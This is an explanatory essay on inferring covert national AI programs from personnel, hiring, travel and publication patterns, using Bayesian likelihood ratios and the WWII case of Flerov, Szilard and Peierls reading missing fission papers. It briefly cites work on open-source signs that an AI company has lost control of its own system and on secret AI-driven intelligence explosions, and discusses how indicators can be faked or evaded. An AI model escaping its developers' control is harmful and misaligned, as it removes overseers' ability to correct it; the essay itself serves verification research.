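# Personnel, Hiring and Publication Patterns as Indicators of National AI Programs

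## What personnel and publication patterns can indicate, and how to weigh them

A national AI program is an artificial-intelligence effort that a state directs or controls. Some governments announce theirs. Others may run one inside an army or an intelligence service and hide its existence, which makes it a covert AI program. Outsiders can rarely inspect a suspected covert program, so they rely on indirect evidence. Some of this evidence comes from changes in scientists' behavior, such as when they stop publishing, change employers, gather in one city, or stop attending conferences abroad. Much of it is public. Analysts call intelligence from public material open-source intelligence, and they call the statistical study of papers, authors, affiliations and citations bibliometrics. Both have long been used to study nuclear and other weapons programs.

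Personnel are a more important indicator for AI than for past weapons programs because AI work leaves fewer other signs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper on policing a ban on such research, argues that AI work is harder to detect because data centers and chips are its only input with a notable physical footprint. Some of the research also needs few chips. Scher cites an earlier estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the technical staff at the top companies at about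 5,000, the critical core probably in the hundreds, and attendance at the leading conferences at about 70,000. A pool that size is small enough to monitor, at least in part. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists monitoring researchers' employment as one way to find hidden computing facilities.

### Four families of indicator

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a suspected program exists than if it does not. Indicators that come from people fall into four groups. Any of them might suggest that a program exists, but they differ in how much they reveal about its subject, size and starting date.

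Publication silence is a marked fall in open papers by people or institutions that used to publish on a subject. It is better evidence of what a program works on and when it began than of its size. The topic on which papers stop suggests the topic of the work. The work probably began no later than the month they stop, since papers already in the queue keep appearing for a while after researchers move to something else. The silence indicates only a minimum size for the program, because it misses everyone who never published. In the classic case, Soviet physicists during the Second World War inferred that the United States was working on fission in secret because American papers on the subject had stopped appearing.

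Evidence of recruitment includes job advertisements, offers to scientists working abroad, and visible moves between employers. The skills an organization looks for give some indication of what it plans to do, and a burst of hiring can show when it is building up, before the main work begins. Advertised posts are a poor measure of size because one advertisement may lead to twenty hires or none, and people who want to keep a program hidden can recruit by telephone instead of advertising.

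Talent concentration, the gathering of many scarce specialists in one organization or place, is the better guide to a program's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the named contributors to three leading models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists leave out people such as data-center staff. Still, a state that wanted to build something comparable from scratch would have needed several hundred specialists, and observers can look for that many people leaving other jobs. Baker and colleagues add that automating AI engineering could reduce the number needed.

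The last type of indicator is a change in travel or conference attendance, such as regular speakers who stop coming, delegations that shrink, or employers that start to require permission for trips. Such changes can show when somebody began to treat a group of people as sensitive and can suggest who belongs to it, but they reveal almost nothing about what the group does.

### Rival explanations

All four signs have other causes. A covert state program is only one of five explanations that an outsider has to keep in play.

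Military work inside open institutions most closely resembles a covert program. A university laboratory may take a defense contract while its staff keep their posts and go on publishing about everything except the contract. This is a national AI program in the broad sense, but its existence may not be secret, so an analyst looking for covert programs has to consider it as another explanation for the same patterns.

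Commercial secrecy can look much like the secrecy of a state program, because a company may also stop publishing when its results are worth money. This incentive could grow with the technology. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, argues that if AI systems took over AI research and produced extremely powerful successors within months, companies would plausibly want to do this in secret. The post also lists objections, including that the risk of a leak rises with the number of employees who know.

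Efforts to prevent espionage or poaching produce similar patterns. Employers, or governments acting for them, keep researchers' names off papers and keep researchers from travelling abroad so that rivals cannot approach or recruit them. A state can impose such rules without running a program of its own. The rest of these patterns come from ordinary career moves, such as retiring, going into management, founding a company or losing interest in a subject.

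*Signals in the Noise* (2026) includes unusual shifts in hiring and the departure of researchers among its proposed open-source signs that an AI company has lost control of one of its own systems.

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book of articles first written for CIA analysts, described a procedure for this situation. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells the analyst to write the explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, and then to work along each row, asking how well that one item fits every explanation. Most people do the reverse. They pick a favorite explanation, find that a great deal of evidence fits it, and never notice that the same evidence fits the others. Heuer's comparison is with a fever, which tells a doctor that the patient is ill and very little about the illness. Filled in for the present case, with rough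 judgments and no measurements behind them, the matrix looks something like this:

| | Covert state program | Military work in open institutions | Commercial secrecy | Protection against espionage or poaching | Ordinary career moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication silence | Likely, on the sensitive topic | Partial | Likely, on whatever earns money | Possible | Likely for individuals, unlikely for whole groups |
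| Recruitment | Quiet or vaguely labeled | Open, perhaps with security vetting | Open | Mostly efforts to retain staff | Normal turnover |
| Talent concentration | Likely | Weak | Likely | Weak | Weak |
| Less travel | Likely | Likely for some staff | Possible | Likely | Scattered |

A halt in publication helps distinguish a covert program from one person's change of job, but it does little to distinguish a covert program from a company protecting its product. Heuer advises analysts to rank explanations by the evidence against them, since a long list of facts can be consistent with almost any explanation. For instance, commercial secrecy is an unlikely explanation when an institute that sells nothing stops publishing.

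The US National Academies recorded the objection that this method does not account for how plausible each explanation was before the evidence came in. A covert program and a job change might explain a missing paper equally well, but job changes are far more common.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem repairs that gap. The base rate is how probable a program is before the indicator is considered. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if a program exists, divided by its probability if none does. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described CIA trials of the theorem in which he took part as an analyst. The trials used it in this form:

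posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds, and the posterior odds are those the analyst should assign after seeing the evidence. In Zlotnick's illustration, if troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2, and seeing them move doubles the odds of war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of institutions of some kind host a covert program, and that publication silence appears at 60% of those with a program and 20% of those without. Silence is then three times as likely where there is a program (a likelihood ratio of 3). Of 1,000 institutions, 30 of the 50 with a program fall silent, and so do 190 of the 950 without one. Of the 220 silent institutions, 190 are false alarms, meaning they have no program. Silence therefore raises the probability of a program from 5% to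 about 14%.

The sign has nearly tripled the probability, but the program is still unlikely. The same ratio gives a much higher probability from a higher starting point. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* works through a medical test with a ratio of 3 for a disease that 20% of patients have, and finds that a patient who tests positive has a 43% chance of having the disease. From a 5% start, a single indicator needs a ratio of 19 to reach even odds. If programs produce silence 60% of the time, silence would have to occur in only about 3% of cases without a program to reach that ratio.

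Neither input is easy to get. Zlotnick says the analyst cannot avoid starting with some estimate of the odds. Ideally it would come from a count of how often comparable states have run such programs, but no such count exists for covert AI programs, so the analyst has to rely on judgment. The chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, also from Heuer's book, describes a well-documented bias in such judgments. Working out a detailed scenario for an unlikely event makes people think it more probable. An analyst who has spent a month imagining how a secret AI laboratory would operate should therefore probably distrust their own 5% estimate.

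The 20% is also a problem because "no program" covers several different situations. Zlotnick calls this a catch-all hypothesis and gives an example of breaking one down. A large power threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. The earlier threats have already persuaded the analyst that the only realistic alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of it, and a country applying that pressure would also move troops. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the report of troop movements doesn't change the analyst's estimate, even though in hindsight it looks like strong evidence of invasion.

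How strongly a silence points to a program can also depend on why institutions of that kind stop publishing. Suppose that, among institutions without a program, one in five has turned secretive for commercial reasons and falls silent 60% of the time, while the other four fall silent 10% of the time. The average is still 20%. If the analyst learns that this institution has turned secretive for commercial reasons, the ratio drops to 60/60, or 1, and the probability of a program stays at 5%. If the analyst learns that it has not, the ratio rises to 60/10, or 6, and the probability reaches 24%. (This assumes that programs are equally common, and equally likely to cause silence, at both kinds of institution.) Finding out why an institution's competitors also stopped publishing may therefore be more useful than counting further missing papers.

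Two more of Zlotnick's warnings apply here. The first is that evidence goes out of date because the hypothesis itself changes over time. A ratio that an analyst estimated when most companies published freely is wrong once many have stopped. The second is that some facts are causes of what the analyst is looking for, while others are effects of it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst scoring evidence mechanically would have counted the warnings as a sign that missiles were on their way, although Kennedy hoped they would keep the missiles out. Similarly, a foreign rival's breakthrough in AI may prompt a state to start a program. The breakthrough is a reason to adjust the starting estimate, but it is not evidence that the program has begun.

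### Reading an absence

Publication silence is an odd sort of evidence because it is an absence. In his chapter on competing hypotheses, Heuer lists reasons expected evidence may be missing: the event has not happened, it is not normally observable, somebody is concealing it, or nobody has looked. He recalls the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence is a clue because the dog would normally have barked at a stranger.

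The chance that an author would have a blank year anyway can be roughly estimated by assuming that papers arrive at random around a steady average. Someone who averages one paper every two years will have a blank year 61% of the time. Even if a secret program stopped every paper, a blank year would be only about 1.6 times (1/0.61) as likely for an author in the program as for one outside it. Someone who averages six papers a year will have a blank year by chance about once in 400 years, which gives a ratio of 400. That ratio is too high, because illness, promotion and new employers stop far more than one busy author in 400 from publishing. If one in ten stops for such reasons, the ratio is about 10. Likewise, a person's absence from a conference means something only if they used to attend nearly every year.

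If silence is evidence of a program, continued publishing must be evidence against one. In the earlier example, 40% of institutions with a program keep publishing, as do 80% of those without, so continued publishing has a likelihood ratio of one half and lowers the probability of a program from 5% to about 2.6%. A clever program might keep its scientists publishing as cover. If so, the 60% assumed to go silent was too high, and silence is a weaker sign than it seemed.

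A search that finds no signs of a program is little evidence that none exists if the search was weak or the program could be well hidden. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, observes that the best spies may never be found and that organizations mistake absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Heuer similarly writes that analysts should not expect to find traces of a well-planned deception readily at hand. In these cases, finding no signs is about as likely with a program as without one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the analyst's starting estimate stays about the same.

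A secret program's size strongly affects whether outsiders will detect it. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a secret effort with many researchers and chips, but might miss a few researchers using ordinary hardware. Finding nothing is therefore fair evidence against a large program but almost none against a small one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that outside observation in general helps states understand the broad shape of one another's activities, such as investment in computing and power, but that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of one another's computations.

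### Indicators that everybody knows

Once a sign is well known, states can manipulate it. A state with a program can avoid a publication silence, for example by steadily releasing older or harmless results under the names of the researchers being watched. If this cuts the chance of silence from 60% to 30%, while the chance without a program stays at 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the probability of a program after a silence is about 7% instead of 14%. A state without a program can fake a silence, perhaps to look more formidable than it is. If that raises the chance of silence without a program from 20% to 40%, the ratio also falls to 1.5.

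Baker and colleagues face a trade-off in designing checks for AI agreements. Publishing the details of a check lets others test and trust it but also helps cheaters evade it, so they tentatively suggest publishing some details and withholding others. They treat open-source information only as a supplement and rank it below personnel-based verification, which means checking compliance through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence about people. They note that personnel-based verification also has a weakness, because a violator can confine the secret to a small, well-vetted and closely watched group.

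Some signs are harder to manipulate than others, and Heuer suggests adding a scale to the matrix for how easily someone could conceal or fake each item. Putting a name on an old manuscript takes almost no effort. Hiding a few hundred specialists who have moved to the same town is much harder, because they have former colleagues, landlords and families, and each measure to conceal them involves more people who might talk. Once both sides know what to look for, talent concentration therefore probably keeps more of its value as an indicator than publication silence does.

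Whether a faked sign works also depends on what its reader already believes. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, concluded from psychological experiments and wartime cases that it is far easier to mislead people by reinforcing their beliefs than by changing them. In the Second World War, the British tried to discredit one of the German agents they had turned, to make the others look more reliable. The Germans went on trusting him, however blatant his behavior. A government already sure that a rival has a secret AI program would be easily fooled by a staged silence in publication, and one sure that there is no such program would be reassured by a staged stream of papers. The same habit can lead people to doubt true reports. Zlotnick imagines an analyst who doubts Cuban refugees' descriptions of missile-like objects near Havana, mainly because he cannot believe that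 Moscow would do anything so foolish.

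## Missing physics papers and the inference of an American bomb, 1939–1945

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist in military service, wrote to Stalin urging him to restart nuclear research. Flerov had looked for new papers on nuclear physics in American journals, found none, and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. It is much harder to show that his inference led to the Soviet bomb, as popular accounts suggest.

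The missing papers concerned fission. At the end of 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron, an uncharged particle from the atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows, slowly in a reactor or all at once in a bomb. Scientists and newspapers openly discussed both reactors and bombs. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as "common knowledge" in 1939, although most nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did.

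### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York with no job, wanted physicists to stop publishing. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which draws on private papers and interviews. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also considered secrecy alien to science.

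After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again to persuade physicists to keep their work secret. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group he correctly guessed was working on uranium. He warned of bombs and promised to cable if his colleagues in New York agreed to withhold their results. But Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

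The Columbia group had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to withhold them from publication. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted a majority vote and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French note arrived, he felt there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

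At the end of March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first. The journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but went along with the plan.

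The French refused to withhold publication. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. He also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and he expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union in any case. An American news service made things worse by mistakenly reporting that the Washington group had already seen the neutrons in February. That group had seen only a few late neutrons from the radioactive debris, which gave no information about a bomb, but to the French it looked as though the Americans were already leaking results.

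Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). A British physicist immediately warned his government in response, and German scientists wrote two separate letters to theirs. Weart thinks the French paper may have prompted Soviet scientists to do the same. At this stage, publication did far more than silence to start nuclear programs.

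### What American physicists held back in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and anything else of military interest. Their silence covered so many subjects that it was poor evidence of a uranium project. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing on fission.

Szilard asked the small US government committee on uranium to organize secrecy. He also suggested paying young physicists to make up for the reputations they would lose by not publishing. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

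Szilard had already held back a paper of his own, finished in February 1940, which concluded that a working reactor was a strong possibility. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay it indefinitely. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

A measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons mattered more. The reactors physicists had in mind needed a moderator, a material that absorbs hardly any neutrons but slows them, so that they split uranium more readily. Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure out of print, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep the figure secret.

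In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

Others had not heard of the campaign. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step towards Turner's new element. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

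The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and they agreed. His committee passed each paper around by mail for comment, released the harmless ones, and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled everything Americans published on fission, without any government involvement.

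The missing carbon figure probably hindered other countries more than any other omission. German scientists measured carbon themselves later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Soviet physicists at first gave carbon little serious thought, and the British also considered it an unlikely choice. Weart suggests that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

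That may be right, but Germany had other handicaps. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes several in *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018). The German physicists were divided among themselves. In 1942 the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg, their best-known theorist, what he needed, and Heisenberg named a very small sum. In August 1945 he was still unclear about how much material a bomb required.

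American secrecy also could not cover work done elsewhere. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, hesitated over but then published a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Holloway recounts that Peierls and Otto Frisch used it in 1940 to show the British government that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton read Peierls's paper and calculated a critical mass of about 10 kilograms.

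A halt in publication does not reliably show when a state program began. American fission papers disappeared from the journals in the summer of 1940, but President Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to explore a bomb until October 1941. An analyst who inferred a state bomb project from the journals in late 1940 would have been nearly a year early. The papers had stopped because physicists were withholding research that might lead to a bomb, mostly on their own initiative.

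### Flerov reads the journals

Flerov had contributed to this literature himself. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak were measuring neutrons from uranium in Leningrad. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, their instrument kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. They had discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without being struck by a neutron.

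Flerov and Petrzhak announced spontaneous fission in the *Physical Review* in 1940, a few weeks after the McMillan and Abelson letter and as Breit's system for withholding fission papers was taking hold. The bookseller and blogger Ptak writes that the paper was of interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, and of great interest to the war effort, but became "publicly invisible" after publication. In the spring of 1939 groups in New York and Paris had reached the same result on neutrons within weeks of each other, so it was reasonable to expect someone to follow up the discovery. Still, one unanswered paper is weak evidence, because physicists neglect good papers for many reasons.

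The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most Soviet nuclear research, and the army sent Flerov to train as an engineer for bombers. He got permission to give a seminar in Kazan, where he argued for resuming the work. He also sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, a letter with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, but received no answer.

Scientific Russia's *Georgij Flerov* gives the popular version, in which Flerov got the idea from foreign journals. He came across some by chance, leafed through them, and found no articles on nuclear questions and nothing by the authors who used to write them. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books in 1995, reports that Flerov had already failed to persuade his colleagues and government officials, and that the missing papers made him more determined. On this account, Flerov found evidence for something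 he already believed, and people are most likely to read too much into a sign when it supports an existing belief.

His interpretation was nevertheless good. The physicists had stopped publishing altogether, which suggested that they were busy with work they could not publish. If they had stopped publishing only on fission, they might have moved on to something else.

The one serious innocent explanation for the missing papers was that American nuclear physicists had dropped uranium for more urgent war work, as Soviet physicists had just done. In 1941 Zeldovich and Khariton submitted the second part of a review of uranium fission to a Soviet journal. This part, which contained their estimate of critical mass, did not appear until 1983, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич 2013), a history from the Leningrad institute where Flerov had worked. An American who applied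 Flerov's method to Soviet journals in early 1942 would probably have inferred a secret program, although the Soviet Union had practically stopped nuclear research.

The American case differed in its timing. Дьяков and Гуревич say open uranium papers disappeared in mid-1940, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war. Anyone who noticed this had good reason to doubt that American physicists had merely moved to other war work.

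Flerov then wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He warned that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of giving up the research at home, in the Nuclear Museum's translation. That sentence is about the danger of delay, and the museum translates nothing he wrote about the journals. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Dyakov and Gurevich write that the fate of the originals of Flerov's letters to the government remains unknown, but that one letter did reach Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defense Committee's official for science. By his own later account, Kaftanov already understood fission and had visited Hahn's laboratory in Berlin while the Soviet Union and Germany were on good terms.

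### What Moscow already knew

The idea of a uranium bomb had reached the Soviet government before Flerov's letter. *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* (Maslov, 1941), sent to the defense commissar in February 1941, proposed military use of a uranium chain reaction. Maslov relied on recent research papers, most of them published abroad.

Soviet intelligence also had a British report that was much more informative than the gap in the journals. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and would take perhaps two or three years. A copy of the report, which also described a way to produce the uranium, reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. In the Nuclear Museum interview Holloway says that it came through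 John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents later known as the Cambridge Five. A reader of American journals could at best infer that a project existed and what it was about.

The Soviet leadership did nothing with it at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that was years away was not urgent. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also found the reports from the Cambridge spies suspiciously good and feared a trap.

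In principle, Flerov's observation could have eased that fear, because a British double agent could plant a false report in Moscow far more easily than he could get American physicists to stop publishing. The missing papers were therefore independent evidence that the report might be true, though only about the American work. Holloway does not describe anyone in Moscow using them this way. He does describe information about German work on a bomb reaching Stalin by a different route. Abram Ioffe, the director of Flerov's old institute, then drafted a directive to set up a project and find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and Stalin signed it on 28 September 1942.

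Historians disagree about who prompted Stalin to resume the research. Peierls thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself. He credited the MAUD report and the intelligence about Germany with making Stalin think seriously about resuming. The officials who consulted scientists about the decision did not tell them about the intelligence. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, gives Beria a larger part, citing Soviet archival documents that show he drew Stalin's attention to American and British plans in early 1942. The Wilson Center's summary of a later Soviet document describes Stalin as "prodded by his own scientists" as well as by intelligence reports. Flerov may therefore have had some influence, although he was one of several scientists the government heard from.

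There is modest evidence that Flerov's letters had an effect. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* dates his recall to 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Дьяков and Гуревич cite a government decision of 5 June 1942 to recall him and other physicists, and the institute took him back that August. They also date the first state decisions on the subject to May 1942, a month after his letter to Stalin. These decisions may have been a response to his letter, but the timing fits a response to Beria's report to Stalin earlier that year just as well.

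Soviet intelligence on American work kept growing. Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, refers to important data on the start of that work that arrived in 1942 and 1943. Kurchatov, whom Stalin chose to lead the Soviet project, first saw the intelligence in the autumn of 1942 and wrote a serious assessment of the MAUD report, which persuaded him that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

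Even then the Soviet project stayed small. Real work began only in the spring of 1943, and in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for about 400 more people for the main laboratory. The project became a high-priority industrial effort in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Holloway cites official figures showing that by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners.

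Flerov's inference was correct but probably not decisive. When he wrote, the United States was working on a bomb, and the papers had disappeared because fission research was being kept secret. The Soviet state already had better information from its agents and was slow to act even on that. Flerov may have helped bring Soviet physicists back to fission a little sooner.

### German and Japanese readers

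German physicists presumably could have noticed the gap, as the Soviet lieutenant Flerov did, but Weart names none who drew the same conclusion. German scientists had themselves stopped publishing on militarily useful subjects in 1939, so they may have regarded wartime silence as normal. Weart's account does not cover Japanese physicists.

The closest thing to evidence on whether German physicists noticed the missing papers comes from August 1945, when the Allies were holding ten leading German scientists in Farm Hall, a bugged house in England. On hearing the first BBC report of Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some dilettante had convinced the Americans that it was an atomic bomb. He accepted the news only after a later bulletin. His disbelief would be surprising if he had long ago inferred a serious American project from the journals. But he could also have suspected a project and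 assumed it would fail, since he had reason to think a bomb was very difficult. The evidence is thin, and this section has nothing comparable for Japan, so whether physicists in either country noticed remains an open question.

### Why the gap was easy to read

Nuclear physics was a small enough field that a specialist could know most of the important authors by name and notice when they were missing from the journals. According to *Атомная эра*, a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, about 30 of the roughly 50 participants at the first Soviet conference on the subject, in 1933, were nuclear physicists, and about 120 scientists attended the second, in 1937. Outside the Soviet Union, Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was running a similar experiment when the French looked for neutrons from fission in early 1939, although the French assumed that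 laboratories everywhere were doing the same.

Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. This made it easy for Breit to stop publication on the subject, and for a foreign reader to check whether anything had come out.

Before the summer of 1940, fission physicists published quickly and often because they feared being overtaken. Three groups reported on fission neutrons in March 1939 alone. After so much open work, a long silence was very unlikely to arise by chance, which made it stronger evidence of secret work.

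Few ordinary causes could explain the silence. Physicists were unlikely to lose interest in the most exciting discovery in their field within 18 months. Commercial secrecy was also unlikely, since nobody yet had a nuclear product to protect. Joliot, who hoped to build an industry, published sooner because he needed a record of discoveries to attract funding. The remaining ordinary explanation was that the physicists had moved to other war work, but the United States was not at war for the first year and a half of the silence.

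## Tracking the whereabouts of weapons scientists

Rudolf Peierls, the refugee physicist in Birmingham, sought signs of a German uranium project by looking at where the German physicists were. Flerov had inferred an American project from missing papers, but Germany's wartime silence in the journals was too broad to point to uranium work.

### German physicists in their usual posts

In an oral history interview excerpted in the American Institute of Physics' *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, Peierls recalled that British intelligence had asked him, through an intermediary, how to find out what Germany was doing. He advised them to keep track of the people likely to be involved and see whether they were away from their universities or had many visitors. His list of names began with Werner Heisenberg. The service replied that this was peculiar, because Heisenberg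 had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and it had no record that he ever left the country. Peierls was horrified and decided to do his own intelligence work from publications.

Each semester the German journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics lectures at every German university. The lists showed practically all the German physicists in their normal places, lecturing on their normal subjects. Peierls said a similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, and not only because of atomic work. He concluded that Germany had "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

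Peierls used this evidence well. He could see in Britain how mobilizing physicists affected university physics. He also thought the lists impossible to fake, because people in a university town would notice if a professor supposedly lecturing there was not. Full lists were also more informative than depleted ones would have been. If half the lecturers had been missing, he could not have known whether they were working on uranium or on some other military project, but their presence was evidence against a large physics project of any kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lists would have looked this normal 10% of the time if Germany had a crash program and 50% of the time if it had none. The likelihood ratio is then one fifth, and an analyst who began at even odds would lower the probability of a crash program to about 17%.

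The lecture lists could not rule out a smaller program, because a professor could work on uranium while still teaching. Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes a roughly similar arrangement in Germany. The army took over uranium research in September 1939 and used the draft to bring in leading physicists, but much of the work went on at their own universities. Heisenberg began his reactor theory at Leipzig, where he already taught. The lists also left out the industrial chemists and engineers needed to produce bomb material.

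Peierls then looked at the exceptions. Heisenberg was not lecturing. A Leipzig student published what was obviously a thesis on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg, but thanked another professor, Friedrich Hund. Heisenberg did give a formal lecture, in Vienna as Peierls remembered it, but it contained nothing new. Peierls concluded, correctly, that Heisenberg "was up to something". The first two clues were not really separate, since Heisenberg's absence from Leipzig for any reason would have produced both. Peierls also noted who was summarizing papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation (sorting uranium-235, which fissions easily, from ordinary uranium) for an abstracting journal. This gave him more names of people probably involved, though he admitted that he did not get them all.

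### What Alsos found

The American effort began later, in the summer of 1942, when the United States set up its first scientific intelligence program, according to a book review in War on the Rocks. The program faltered until September 1943, when the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, absorbed it under General Leslie Groves. The Alsos mission grew out of this program. Its scientists and soldiers advanced just behind the invading armies to capture German physicists and laboratories.

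American intelligence followed Heisenberg in particular. *From the Discovery of Nuclear Fission to the Atomic Bomb*, a course page and not a strong source, lists his wartime lectures abroad, including Copenhagen in 1941, Budapest in 1941 and 1942, Zürich in 1942 and 1944, and the occupied Netherlands in 1943. Moe Berg, who worked for the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, attended the 1944 Zürich lecture with orders to kill Heisenberg if Germany was succeeding in building a bomb.

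Each of these trips needed several official approvals. A government that saw Heisenberg as the key to a war-winning weapon would probably not have let him visit neutral Switzerland in 1944, within reach of Allied agents. But it might have allowed the visit for prestige, so the trips were only moderate evidence against a crash program. They also show why his absence from the Leipzig lecture list was hard to interpret without knowing where else he went.

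The mission settled the question by capturing papers and people. In Strasbourg in November 1944 it read documents that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a member of Heisenberg's group, had left behind, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by Henry Lowenhaupt, who served on the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence staff and later at the CIA, supports this conclusion. It reports that when the war ended the Germans were just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor, had tried several methods of separating isotopes without bringing any of them near production, and had suffered from poor coordination and "paltry official backing".

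Peierls's conclusion held up well. One later CIA historian writes that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but this is hard to reconcile with Lowenhaupt's account. Germany had no working reactor or isotope plant, so it had no way to make the material for a bomb.

Once Alsos had established that Germany was not ahead, its main task became keeping German scientists and equipment out of Soviet hands, though it did not capture all of them.

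### German scientists in the Soviet Union

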